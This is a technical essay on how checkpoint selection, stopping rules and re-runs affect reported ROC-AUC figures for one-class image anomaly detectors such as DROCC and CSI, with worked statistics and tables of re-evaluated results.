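Training loss is the most obvious guide to when to stop because it requires no anomalies, but it can keep falling while detection gets worse.

### Why a falling loss can hide worse detection

A DROCC network's training loss can fall while its detection of real anomalies gets worse. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a dog an output of 2 and the artificial anomaly next to it an output of −2. With $\mu = 1$, the two terms of the loss add up to 0.25. Some epochs later the outputs are 4 and −4, and the loss has fallen to 0.04. Over the same epochs, the output for a new dog might rise from 2 to 4 and the output for a cat from 1 to 4.5. The cat now scores higher than the dog, so the network gets this pair wrong. No cat contributes to the loss, so training does nothing to prevent this.

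CSI has the same problem, because a network that gets better at its training task may do so for cats too.

DROCC's loss is an especially poor guide for choosing a checkpoint, because its min-max training alternates weight updates with a search for new artificial anomalies. Losses from different epochs are therefore computed on different examples, and a rise may mean either that the network got worse or that the new anomalies are harder.

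Min-max training can also circle the solution without reaching it. In the simplest example, one player adjusts $x$ to decrease $xy$ and the other adjusts $y$ to increase it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. Starting at $(1, 0)$ with a step size of 0.1, they move to $(1, 0.1)$, then to $(0.99, 0.2)$, and continue around the solution, getting slightly further from it with each step. This problem is less extreme in DROCC because its search starts from fresh noise for every batch and has no weights of its own to train. But correcting one mistake can still create another, and the scores of real anomalies can shift as a side effect.

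A small shift in scores lowers a weak detector's ROC-AUC more than a strong one's. Suppose the scores of normal images and anomalies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the anomalies' curve moves towards the normal one by a tenth of a standard deviation. A ROC-AUC of 74%, about DROCC's level, falls by 2.3 points, while one of 94.3%, CSI's level, falls by 0.9 points because fewer pairs of a normal image and an anomaly have nearly equal scores.

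### Evidence that the stopping epoch matters

The most direct evidence about DROCC comes from particle physics. Caron and colleagues measured its ROC-AUC after every epoch and saw "significant fluctuations", though they don't say how large they were. They warn that stopping at an arbitrary point can lead to poor results in the final test, so they used simulated signals during validation to decide when to stop and to help choose settings. They call this weak supervision, and in their conclusions they describe DROCC as semi-supervised.

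Even with this help, DROCC was not their best method. In a test that treated collisions producing four top quarks as the anomalies, DROCC's best ROC-AUC was 71%, while one of their own methods reached 75.4% with no such signals in validation. Their data and networks are very different from CIFAR-10 and LeNet, so the fluctuations may be larger or smaller for photographs.

In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied another kind of min-max detector, in which two networks train against each other. A generator learns to reconstruct normal images from noisy copies, and a discriminator learns to tell the reconstructions from real images. At test time, the discriminator's output for the reconstructed image is the anomaly score. Training can stop too early, while the generator is still poor, or go on too long, until the reconstructions look so real that the discriminator can't reliably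 distinguish them from real images.

They tested this detector on UCSD Ped2, a set of surveillance videos in which pedestrians are normal and anomalies include bicycles, skateboards and vehicles. The detector's ROC-AUC changed substantially even from one epoch to the next.

Their remedy is a second training phase, in which they freeze the generator and train only the discriminator for 75 steps to tell good reconstructions from bad ones. Some of the bad ones come from a copy of the generator saved after its first epoch. They make others by blending two of these poor reconstructions and passing the result through the fully trained generator. The generator no longer changes while the discriminator trains, which probably explains why the results became steadier. The ROC-AUC rose from 92.9% to 98.1% and depended much less on when the first phase ended. Running the second phase for longer did not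 worsen the results.

Zaheer and colleagues still used anomalies to pick a stopping point. They ended the first phase after 20 to 30 epochs because the original detector's ROC-AUC peaked in that range, and nobody can find those peaks with videos of pedestrians alone. This probably helped the original detector more than the improved one, so it doesn't undermine their comparison. But 92.9% is higher than someone should expect from the original detector if they have to stop training it without seeing any anomalies.

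### How much the best checkpoint exaggerates

Suppose a run saves $n$ checkpoints whose ROC-AUCs are independent and normally distributed with mean $M$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The ROC-AUC of checkpoint $i$ is then $M + \sigma Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable.

The highest of the $n$ values of $Z_i$ is below $z$ only if all of them are. This has probability $\Phi(z)^n$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a single one is below $z$. Differentiating gives the density of the highest value, $n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The expected ROC-AUC of the best checkpoint is therefore

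$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\,(M + \sigma Z_i)\Big] = M + \sigma c_n, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

For 40 checkpoints, $c_{40}$ is about 2.16. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the best checkpoint is expected to be 2.16 × 2 = 4.3 points above the mean, so a detector with a mean of 70% would appear in a results table at 74.3%.

| Checkpoints measured | $c_n$ | Expected excess with a standard deviation of 2 points |
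|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

Real checkpoints, unlike those in this illustration, aren't independent. Neighbouring epochs have similar weights, so their ROC-AUCs tend to rise and fall together. If the 40 checkpoints consisted of ten groups of four nearly identical networks, the excess would be 3.1 points, the same as for ten independent checkpoints. A learning rate that falls towards zero makes the last checkpoints more alike and reduces the excess further.

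If someone picks the best epoch separately for each CIFAR-10 class, each of the ten figures is about 4.3 points too high, and so is their average. Picking one epoch for all ten classes reduces the excess to about 1.4 points, because the ten-class average varies by only $2/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.63 points.

Picking the best checkpoint also makes a method look more stable than it is. In the example, single checkpoints vary by 2 points, but the best of 40 varies by only about 1 point from run to run. A small standard deviation in a results table may therefore come from the selection.

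Chance in the choice of test images does not explain the whole excess. With 1,000 normal images and 9,000 anomalies, that choice gives a ROC-AUC near 74% a standard error of a little under 1 point. Much of that error affects all the checkpoints alike, since they are tested on the same images. Most of a 2-point swing between epochs would therefore be a real difference in how well the networks detect these anomalies. The best checkpoint really is better at this test, but picking it out requires anomalies, and it may not be the best one for other kinds of anomaly.

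### Lucky peaks and real declines

A gap between the best and last checkpoints can also mean that detection gets worse late in training. For example, two detectors might each train for 40 epochs. Detector A's ROC-AUC varies randomly by 2 points around 70% throughout. Detector B's has no random variation, but climbs to 74.3% at epoch 15 and then falls to 70%. The expected gap is 4.3 points for both.

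Retraining from new random weights can distinguish them. If detector A's best epoch was 23 in the first run, stopping there in the second gives an expected ROC-AUC of 70%. Stopping detector B at epoch 15 gives 74.3% again. Averaging the curves of many runs also shows the difference, with a flat line for A and a hump for B.

Like detector B, Deep SVDD and PANDA can get worse with long training. Measuring only the last checkpoint of such a method gives a fair result for the training recipe as written. A shorter training run might do better, but its length would have to be chosen without looking at anomalies.

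### What is known about DROCC's checkpoint

Goyal and colleagues do not say which checkpoint their CIFAR-10 results come from, and their table of settings for the ten classes doesn't include the number of epochs.

They also don't say whether the validation data for these experiments contained anomalies. They do describe the validation set for the speech task, in which training includes some known negatives. It had 600 recordings of the wanted word, 600 of other words and 600 synthetic near misses, such as "Marlin" for "Marvin". They therefore validated on the kind of difficult negative that the final test used.

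Their choice of $\mu$ suggests that they used real anomalies for CIFAR-10 too. They say they chose it by cross-validation from the values 0.5 and 1. $\mu$ multiplies the part of the loss that comes from artificial anomalies, so a smaller value nearly always gives a smaller loss. Cross-validation on that loss would have picked 0.5 almost every time, but the table lists 1 for four classes. They may have compared the two values by some other measure on normal images, but it seems likelier that they used ROC-AUC on real anomalies.

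DROCC's official CIFAR-10 script (Goyal and Jain, 2020) passes the test images to the trainer, the code that runs the training loop, along with the training images and the name of the measure, "AUC". The trainer could therefore calculate the ROC-AUC on the test set during training. The script doesn't show whether the trainer only prints the result or uses it to decide which weights to keep, so DROCC's checkpoint rule is unconfirmed.

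The disabled lines build a validation set and put it where the active code puts the test set, so the trainer uses the test images as it would have used validation images. If it keeps the checkpoint with the highest ROC-AUC, the active code selects on the test set. With the disabled lines restored, the same rule would be a reasonable use of a validation set, though no longer strictly one-class.

The same pattern appears with tables of medical and biological measurements. Goyal and colleagues describe a random split into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, but Goyal and Jain's preparation scripts for these tables write only a training file and a test file.

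The training length is also uncertain. The example command for airplanes runs for 40 epochs, the script's default is 100, and the commands for the tables use 100 or 200. The learning rate falls to a tenth of its starting value after 40% of training and to a hundredth after 80%, so in a 40-epoch run only about the last eight epochs use the lowest rate. This should reduce the swings near the end, but changing the length of the run also changes the epochs at which the rate drops.

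### What is known about CSI's checkpoint

Tack and colleagues are clearer about training length. In describing the 1,000-epoch training, they mention no validation set or early stopping, which suggests that they measured the network at epoch 1,000. But they don't say so, and they could still have picked an earlier checkpoint afterwards. CSI's rule for choosing a checkpoint is therefore unconfirmed too, although there is less reason to suspect a problem than with DROCC.

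CSI's training also leaves less to gain from picking a checkpoint. It doesn't search for difficult points, so its training task doesn't change as the network improves. Its learning rate falls during training, which should make the last few dozen checkpoints nearly the same.

A rough calculation shows how much picking the best checkpoint could inflate each method's results. Suppose each of DROCC's CIFAR-10 figures came from the best of 40 independent checkpoints. Goyal and colleagues report standard deviations averaging 1.1 points. Under that assumption, these measure the spread among the best checkpoints, and individual checkpoints would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Picking the best would then inflate DROCC's figures by about 5 points, roughly half of its lead over Deep SVDD. CSI's reported standard deviations average 0.1 points, so even picking the best of 1,000 independent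 checkpoints would inflate its figures by only about 1 point, much less than its 4.2-point lead over the closest rival.

Both estimates are probably too high, because they treat checkpoints as independent and count all variation between runs as variation between checkpoints. If the authors measured the last checkpoint, this bias is zero.

### Stopping rules and their costs

The simplest rule is to fix the training length in advance and evaluate the last checkpoint once. This needs no anomalies or held-back images, so it is the fairest default for comparing one-class methods. But the last checkpoint may coincide with a temporary drop in performance. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of such drops but takes more computing. With five runs and a standard deviation of 2 points, the average has a standard error of 0.9 points.

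If researchers choose the training length by looking at ROC-AUC curves on the test set, as Zaheer and colleagues did for their first phase, some of the selection bias comes back. Reusing a length that worked on another dataset avoids this, but that length may suit the new data badly. Copying the number of epochs is also not enough, because the number of training steps depends on the batch size. Forty epochs on one CIFAR-10 class take about 800 steps with the batch size of 256 in Goyal and Jain's example command, but about 1,600 with their script's default of 128.

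Another option is to stop training when the loss on held-out normal images stops falling. This can show that a network has memorised its training images, but it leaves fewer images for training and can favour a collapsed Deep SVDD network. For DROCC, one could generate artificial anomalies around the held-out images and use the same set at every epoch, so that the results are comparable. A collapsed network would do badly on these anomalies, but the results would still only measure how well the network detects altered images of dogs.

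Artificial anomalies can make a detector worse. Zaheer and colleagues tested a variant that used the blended images directly, without passing them through the trained generator. Its ROC-AUC was 88.5%, lower than without the second phase.

Caron and colleagues use artificial anomalies to select models for their method, which trains a network to separate ordinary collisions from distorted copies. They adjust the distortion until the network reaches a ROC-AUC of about 85%, because a much higher value would mean the task is too easy and a much lower value would mean it is too hard. They then average the scores of the four models closest to that target. This step uses no signals, but the target comes from earlier searches that trained on known signals.

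Averaging ROC-AUC over the last epochs reduces the effect of a single lucky or unlucky checkpoint. If the scores of the last ten checkpoints are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.63 points. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real reduction will be smaller. The researcher has to fix the number of checkpoints beforehand. If detection is getting worse over those epochs, the average will include some of the decline.

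An average ROC-AUC also describes how a typical checkpoint performs, but a user needs one specific detector. One solution is to put the ten networks' scores for each image on a common scale and average them. The combined detector may do better than the individual networks, but it needs ten times as many passes through a network. For CSI, that would mean 400 passes per test image instead of 40. Averaging the networks' weights instead would require only as many passes as a single network, but someone would have to test whether the averaged network still works.

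The most direct solution is a validation set with real anomalies, kept separate from the test set. It can reveal both a collapse and a slow decline, but the method is then no longer strictly one-class. The validation set also needs to be fairly large. With 50 normal images and 50 anomalies, a ROC-AUC near 74% has a standard error of about 5 points, which makes it hard to judge 2-point changes between epochs.

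The choice of validation anomalies also matters. Caron and colleagues used different signals for validation and for the final test, so their result is evidence about signals they hadn't planned for. The disabled lines in Goyal and Jain's code would take validation anomalies from the same nine CIFAR-10 classes that the test uses. The photographs are different, but a checkpoint chosen because it rejects cats and trucks has an advantage when the test uses those classes too. Holding some classes back for the final test would remove that advantage, but the result would then cover fewer kinds of anomaly and would no longer be comparable with the published averages.

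## What re-evaluations found

The best way to check DROCC's 74.2% and CSI's 94.3% would be to re-run each method with a training length fixed in advance, evaluate the last checkpoint once, and report that procedure. A literature search found no such re-run of either method on one-class images, though one may exist. It also found no comparison of the best and last checkpoints from the same runs, and no attempt by anyone outside the original team to reproduce CSI's 94.3%.

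The existing evidence is less direct. Two papers that introduce rival detectors include new runs of DROCC's official code. *Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection* (2023) introduces DO2HSC, which classifies an image as normal if its features lie between two concentric spheres. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) introduces RGP, which maps normal images onto a simple shape such as the surface of a sphere.

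Tack and colleagues re-ran three methods that compete with CSI. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues introduced FCDD, a detector that also shows which parts of an image look anomalous, in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). Bertoldo and Decencière repeated most of the experiments on FCDD in *[Reproducibility Report] Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2022).

The table gives ROC-AUC in percent, averaged over the normal classes unless it says otherwise.

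| Method | Dataset | Reported | Re-evaluated | Who ran it | Checkpoint rule | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROCC | CIFAR-10 | 74.2 | 69.6 | *Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection* | Not stated | Official code; settings for each class not stated |
| DROCC | CIFAR-10 | 74.2 | 70.1 | *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* | Not stated | Official code; settings for each class not stated |
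| CSI | CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | Not found | | | |
| GOAD | CIFAR-10 | 88.2 | 85.1 | Tack and colleagues | Not stated | ResNet-18 instead of WRN-10-4 |
| Rotation prediction | CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 88.4 | Tack and colleagues | Not stated | ResNet-18 instead of WRN-16-4 |
| Rotation prediction | CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 86.8 | Sohn and colleagues | Not stated | Separate implementation and training schedule |
| Rotation and shift prediction | CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 89.8 | Tack and colleagues | Not stated | ResNet-18 instead of WRN-16-4 |
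| FCDD | CIFAR-10 | Class results | Each within 0.5 points | Bertoldo and Decencière | Not stated | Original code and default settings |
| FCDD | Fashion-MNIST | Class results | Each within 1 point | Bertoldo and Decencière | Not stated | Original code and default settings |

None of these re-runs comes with a stated checkpoint rule, so the table can't show how much of any gap comes from the checkpoint.

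The table leaves out figures that later papers copied from earlier ones. For example, the DROCC, CSI, DO2HSC and RGP papers give identical figures for Deep SVDD's ten CIFAR-10 results. Because these figures all come from one measurement, they don't show whether Deep SVDD's 64.8% can be repeated.

### DROCC falls by four to five points

Both re-runs of DROCC put its CIFAR-10 mean near 70%. The changes from the published figures, in brackets, are very uneven across classes.

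| Normal class | Reported | DO2HSC re-run | RGP re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 81.7 | 82.1 (+0.4) | 80.1 (−1.6) |
| Automobile | 76.7 | 64.8 (−11.9) | 73.4 (−3.3) |
| Bird | 66.7 | 69.2 (+2.5) | 68.8 (+2.1) |
| Cat | 67.1 | 64.4 (−2.7) | 63.4 (−3.7) |
| Deer | 73.6 | 72.8 (−0.8) | 70.8 (−2.8) |
| Dog | 74.4 | 66.5 (−7.9) | 65.0 (−9.4) |
| Frog | 74.4 | 68.6 (−5.8) | 68.8 (−5.6) |
| Horse | 71.4 | 67.5 (−3.9) | 71.1 (−0.3) |
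| Ship | 80.0 | 79.3 (−0.7) | 63.8 (−16.2) |
| Truck | 76.2 | 60.6 (−15.6) | 75.5 (−0.7) |
| Mean | 74.2 | 69.6 (−4.6) | 70.1 (−4.1) |

The two re-runs' means are only half a point apart, but this is partly by chance. They differ by about 15 points on both ships and trucks, in opposite directions, so these differences nearly cancel. They agree to within about 2 points on six of the ten classes, and both are well below the published figures for dogs and frogs. The two papers may also share authors, so they shouldn't count as independent checks.

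With a mean of 70%, DROCC leads Deep SVDD by about 5 points instead of 9.4. The new means are close to the 69.3% that Goyal and colleagues reported for a version of DROCC that uses random negatives instead of searching for difficult anomalies. The search may therefore have had no effect in the re-runs, perhaps because the step size in the published settings is tiny. This would fit the results for dogs, where random negatives gave 65.9%, but not those for deer, where random negatives gave 56.1% and both re-runs got above 70%.

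Picking the best of 40 checkpoints could inflate DROCC's figures by up to about 5 points, which is close to the size of the gap, but this explanation fits the per-class results poorly. Selection should raise the scores of most classes by a few points each, whereas automobiles and trucks account for more than half of the total shortfall in the DO2HSC re-run, and ships and dogs account for more than half in the RGP re-run. Birds scored higher in both re-runs than in the original.

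The re-run results may also come from the best checkpoints. *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation* (2025) describes saving "the best-performing model throughout the training" as the standard protocol in one-class anomaly detection, but that passage doesn't specify which data are used to choose the model. The paper lists PLAD, another rival of DROCC, among the papers that follow this protocol. If the DROCC re-runs also followed it, checkpoint selection would have raised their figures too, and the gap would need another explanation.

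Different settings are a more likely explanation. DROCC's published radii range from 8 to 40 depending on the class, so using the example command for airplanes on every class would give a good result for airplanes and unpredictable results for the other classes. Neither paper lists the radii used in its re-run.

Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival method carefully than their own. For RGP on images, the settings include a loss weight with six candidate values and a neighbour count with four, and both vary between classes. *Perturbation Learning Based Anomaly Detection* (2022), which introduced PLAD, wrongly attributes to DROCC Deep SVDD's assumption that normal data lie inside a sphere in feature space.

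The RGP paper also reports a DROCC re-run on Fashion-MNIST, with a mean of 88.9%. This doesn't help check the published results, because Goyal and colleagues didn't test DROCC on that dataset.

### CSI's rivals on a common network

Tack and colleagues trained CSI with a ResNet-18, but the published results for competing methods came from wide residual networks, which have fewer layers but more features per layer. To make the comparison fairer, they re-ran three competing methods with a ResNet-18.

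The change made GOAD worse on all ten classes, by 0.9 points (ships) to 7.1 points (frogs). Rotation prediction gained 12.2 points on deer and 10.8 on cats but changed by only 0.2 on automobiles. Predicting shifts as well as rotations gave almost the same mean as before, and no class's score changed by more than 3 points.

These gaps can't be attributed to the checkpoint or the network alone, because both changed. A re-run in a new codebase can also change the learning rate, the training length or the way it alters images, and GOAD's settings may have suited its old network better.

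The re-runs change one conclusion, about how much shift prediction adds to rotation prediction. In the original results, adding it raised the mean by 6.8 points, from 83.3% to 90.1%. On a ResNet-18, it raised the mean by only 1.4 points, from 88.4% to 89.8%. Most of the apparent benefit of predicting shifts therefore disappears when the rotation-only detector has a better network or better training.

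Three groups have published four mean scores for rotation prediction on the same test. Hendrycks and colleagues got 83.3%, Sohn and colleagues 86.8%, and Tack and colleagues 88.4% in their re-run and 88.6% in their ablation. These scores differ by up to 5.3 points, which is more than CSI's 4.2-point lead over the best published rival, so a better implementation alone could produce a lead of that size.

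CSI still beats the re-run of rotation and shift prediction by 4.5 points when both use the same network. Neither method's standard deviation exceeds 0.5 points in any class, so chance can't explain the lead. But the same team trained both methods and had more reason to make CSI perform well.

The CIFAR-100 comparison depends even more on Tack and colleagues, because the closest rival's score of 79.8% on the 20 superclasses comes from one of their own re-runs, not from the rival's designers. But CSI leads by almost 10 points, and only a very poor re-run could account for all of it.

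### A close reproduction of FCDD

FCDD's network turns an image into a coarse grid of anomaly scores, which it can enlarge into a map of suspicious regions or average into a score for the whole image. It trains with outlier images, which for CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-100. Using outliers makes FCDD easier to train than DROCC or CSI, but also means it isn't a strict one-class method.

Bertoldo and Decencière ran the original code with its default settings and trained each detector five times, as the original team had. On CIFAR-10, their class results differed from the published ones by 0.3 points on average and 0.5 at most. On Fashion-MNIST, the average difference was 0.6 points and the largest was 1 point. The original paper rounds its Fashion-MNIST class results to whole percentage points, so rounding could account for up to half a point of each difference.

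Outside researchers reproduced a published result on one-class images very closely. They needed about a month of one person's time, and training a CIFAR-10 detector took about 34 minutes. They praised the clear description and the scripts, whose default settings matched the paper. They couldn't complete the ImageNet experiments, partly because their graphics cards had too little memory for the original settings.

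But a match like this can't rule out a checkpoint rule that inflates the result. If the original script picks the best checkpoint on the test set, anyone who runs it unchanged gets the same inflated result. There is no particular reason to suspect this of FCDD. Close agreement is evidence about the code and the description, but readers can't know which checkpoint the result describes unless the paper states how it was chosen.

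In one experiment, Bertoldo and Decencière recorded how FCDD's test scores changed during training on MVTec-AD, a dataset of photographs of manufactured objects and materials, some with defects. They trained FCDD on normal photographs and on copies with coloured blobs added as artificial anomalies, then tested how well it found defective pixels. They scored 21 checkpoints between epochs 1 and 200 for 7 of the dataset's 15 categories, with up to six runs per category.

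Two of the carpet runs peaked early and then got steadily worse. The hazelnut runs often came close to their best result within a few epochs, probably because most of the network's weights were pretrained on ImageNet and frozen. Bertoldo and Decencière point out that nobody could have used these curves to decide when to stop training, since they come from the test set. They suspect that the blobs are too unlike real defects to be good training examples. DROCC also trains on artificial anomalies, so it could have a similar problem. The curves can't show how large its decline would be, because they measure performance on defective pixels, not whole images.

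### DROCC on tables of measurements

*Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection* lists DROCC scores on tabular data rather than images: 0.78 on thyroid records and 0.69 on heart recordings. It doesn't mark either score as a re-run, so they may be copies of the original results.

Even a genuine re-run on tables would say little about 74.2% on photographs, because the data, the network and the measure all differ. Papers in this area usually report the F1 score for tables. With precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that are anomalies) and recall $R$ (the share of anomalies that the detector flags), it is

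$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Unlike ROC-AUC, F1 depends on the threshold. For RGP, the threshold is a percentile of the scores on the training data, and that percentile varies between datasets. Two people could train identical detectors and publish different F1 scores because they chose different thresholds. Suppose a test set contains 10 anomalies. If the detector flags 10 items and 8 are anomalies, its F1 is 0.80. If a lower threshold makes it flag 20 items and 9 are anomalies, its F1 is 0.60.

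### What many-class benchmarks can add

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is a public benchmark that runs the same tests on many OOD detectors. It takes its normal images from a dataset with many labelled classes and its anomalies from other datasets. Its results for CSI therefore can't be used to check CSI's one-class result of 94.3%, and are more relevant to CSI's labelled version.

The benchmark is still useful as evidence about common practice. A review of more than 100 recent papers found no consistent choice of anomaly datasets, which makes results hard to compare. It also found "pervasive" leakage of information about the test anomalies into researchers' methods, which makes results overoptimistic. Using those anomalies to choose a checkpoint would be one example.

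In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) measured how much small experimental details affect the results. They trained ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, applied seven OOD scores to each and changed one detail at a time.

The random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images, had a large effect on how well some scores detected anomalies. Ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their seeds had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. But when the anomalies were photographs of house numbers, the ROC-AUC of a nearest-neighbour score varied by 50 points between the best and worst seeds. The ROC-AUC of the largest class probability, the score Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced, varied by only 3.3 points. Depending on the seed, the nearest-neighbour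 score could rank first or last among the seven scores.

Szyc and colleagues suggest that training a classifier determines the boundaries between classes fairly well but only loosely constrains the rest of the feature space. Scores based on distances between features therefore vary much more than scores based on the classifier's outputs.

Three public implementations of roughly the same ResNet had accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%, but the ROC-AUC of a score based on their largest raw output ranged from 70.1% to 89.0%. Changing either the split between training and test images or the way images were altered during training moved some scores by more than 20 points. Choosing a different random sample of anomalies from the same dataset moved results by only about 1 point.

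They also measured the detectors after every epoch. When the anomalies were images of house numbers, ROC-AUC still fluctuated strongly after accuracy had levelled off, enough to change which method ranked first. It was steadier when the anomalies came from the other CIFAR dataset. The one-versus-rest test resembles the CIFAR case, since all its images come from CIFAR-10.

These results don't transfer directly to CSI or DROCC. CSI's score uses distances between features, but its standard deviations over five trials are at most 0.2 points. For these methods too, a phrase such as "we used a ResNet" leaves out details that can change a result by more than most papers' claimed improvements.

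Choosing which run to report can also cause a gap between published and re-run results. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes a re-run of Fort and colleagues' many-class detector, which had a published ROC-AUC of 95.5% with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. Five new runs averaged 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The run with the best classification accuracy reached 95.2%, so selecting a good run could explain the gap. One-class detectors have no classification accuracy, so picking their best run probably requires using anomalies.

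### Finding the cause of a gap

The safest way to explain a gap is to start from the original experiment and change one thing at a time.

If the original team has released trained weights, as Tack and colleagues have for CSI, the first step is to score the test images with them. If the result is lower than the reported one, training can't be the cause, so the difference must come from the scoring or from how the images are prepared.

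Image preprocessing can greatly affect DROCC because its radius assumes images with a variance of 1. If someone scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1 instead, their standard deviation is about a quarter, so a radius of 8 is equivalent to about 32 on the intended scale. The code would still run normally, but it would train a much looser boundary.

The next step is to retrain with the original code, network and settings, using several seeds to show how much the result varies by chance. Changing the network or the settings is worthwhile only after that.

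The order of these changes can affect how much of the difference is attributed to each. Suppose a detector scores 74% with its original network and radius, 70% with a new network, 71% with a new radius and 73% with both. Changing the network lowers the score by 4 points if it is done first, but raises it by 2 if the radius has already been changed. This could easily happen with DROCC, because a radius that suits one network may not suit another. A re-evaluation should therefore report all four results.

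The choice of checkpoint is easier to isolate than any other cause. A single run can save all its checkpoints, and comparing the best with the last keeps the seed, network, data preparation and settings the same. But the best checkpoint can never score below the last, so random variation between checkpoints will usually produce a gap even if training has levelled off.

*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) describes a way to divide this gap, tested on detectors of anomalous graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. It finds the best epoch in one run, then evaluates the same epoch in a run with a different seed. If $A$ is the ROC-AUC of a checkpoint in the second run, the gap splits into two parts:

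$$A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{last}} = (A_{\text{transferred}} - A_{\text{last}}) + (A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{transferred}})$$

Part of the gain from reporting the best checkpoint instead of the last comes from stopping at a better time, and this part carries over to a new run. The rest comes from selecting the checkpoint on the same data that produce the reported figure. For example, if the last checkpoint scores 70%, the best scores 75%, and stopping a new run at the first run's best epoch gives 72.5%, each part is 2.5 points. On graphs, the second part was about half of the total. Someone who has only normal data can't obtain either part, because finding the first run's best epoch requires anomalies.

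The same paper also shuffles the test labels, so that "normal" and "anomaly" no longer mean anything, and takes the highest ROC-AUC from the whole run, which is above 50% by luck alone. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a random ROC-AUC has a standard deviation of just under 1 point, so the best of 40 independent checkpoints would reach about 52%. Selecting the best checkpoint inflates the score much more on small test sets. With 50 normal items and 50 anomalies, the best of 40 would reach about 62%.

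*Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) compares rules for choosing an epoch on images of industrial parts and human tissue. The rules include using the full validation set, using the loss and taking the last epoch. Using the full validation set gave the best results. Some detectors, including DFM and DFKDE, had identical results under every rule. DFM and DFKDE fit a statistical model to features from a pretrained network, so they have no series of epochs to choose from. The same kind of experiment would be easy to design for DROCC and CSI, because the networks need training only once for all the rules.

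### When a gap is larger than chance

A gap means little until we know how much results vary between runs. Suppose the original result averages $n_1$ runs with a standard deviation of $s_1$, and the re-run averages $n_2$ runs with a standard deviation of $s_2$. The standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. For example, with five runs on each side and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the gap is 1.3 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 1 point but is unlikely to produce a gap of 4.

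For DROCC, whether chance could explain the gaps depends on which estimate of the spread we use. Goyal and colleagues' standard deviations imply that a ten-class mean from single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, if the classes vary independently. The difference between two such means would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The gaps of 4.1 and 4.6 points are about seven and eight times that, so by this estimate they are too large to be chance.

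The two re-runs suggest a much larger spread. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between them for a single class is about 7.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.3 for one run of one class and 1.7 for a ten-class mean. If the original result was that noisy too, the gap between it and the average of the re-runs is only about two standard errors. This estimate probably overstates the effect of chance, since some of the disagreement may come from different settings. Still, the re-runs are weaker evidence against the 74.2% than their similar means suggest.

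Five runs per class with the published settings would settle most of this, because the ten-class mean would have a standard error of about 0.75 points even with the larger spread. This would mean training only 50 small networks, each for a short time. The same experiment for CSI would take far more computing, which may be why nobody outside the original team seems to have published one.

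## What happens when the test is changed

A published figure can be reproducible and still be a poor guide to how a detector handles other images. Tack and colleagues found an example when they trained CSI on all of CIFAR-10 without labels. Two popular sets of test anomalies, made by shrinking photographs from ImageNet and the scene collection LSUN, contained artefacts from faulty resizing. CSI's ROC-AUC was 97.5% on the faulty LSUN images and 90.3% on a correctly resized version. For rotation and shift prediction, it fell from 92.8% to 81.6%. Anyone who re-ran CSI on the faulty images would presumably get about 97.5% again, but part of that figure comes from detecting the resizing artefacts.

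DROCC's 74.2% and CSI's 94.3% also come from a single test. Its photographs are mostly upright and have not been tampered with, and most of the anomalies look quite unlike the normal class. Other experiments change these conditions.

### Rotated photographs

Geom trains a network to recognise flips, shifts and 90-degree rotations. Goyal and colleagues argued that Geom would struggle if the normal images already came in many orientations. They had noticed that it did poorly on airplanes, which CIFAR-10 shows at various angles. To test this, they flipped CIFAR-10's photographs and rotated them by up to 30 degrees. The means in this table are over the ten rows.

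| Normal class | Geom, original | Geom, altered | DROCC, original | DROCC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 74.7 | 62.4 | 81.6 | 77.2 |
| Automobile | 95.7 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| Bird | 78.1 | 50.6 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
| Cat | 72.4 | 52.5 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| Deer | 87.8 | 65.7 | 73.6 | 71.1 |
| Dog | 87.8 | 69.6 | 74.4 | 71.3 |
| Frog | 83.4 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 71.2 |
| Horse | 95.5 | 84.8 | 71.4 | 63.5 |
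| Ship | 93.3 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| Truck | 91.3 | 85.7 | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Mean | 86.0 | 69.1 | 74.2 | 71.6 |

Geom lost 16.9 points and DROCC only 2.7, which put DROCC ahead on seven of the ten classes. Geom dropped almost to chance on birds and cats but kept a large lead on horses and trucks.

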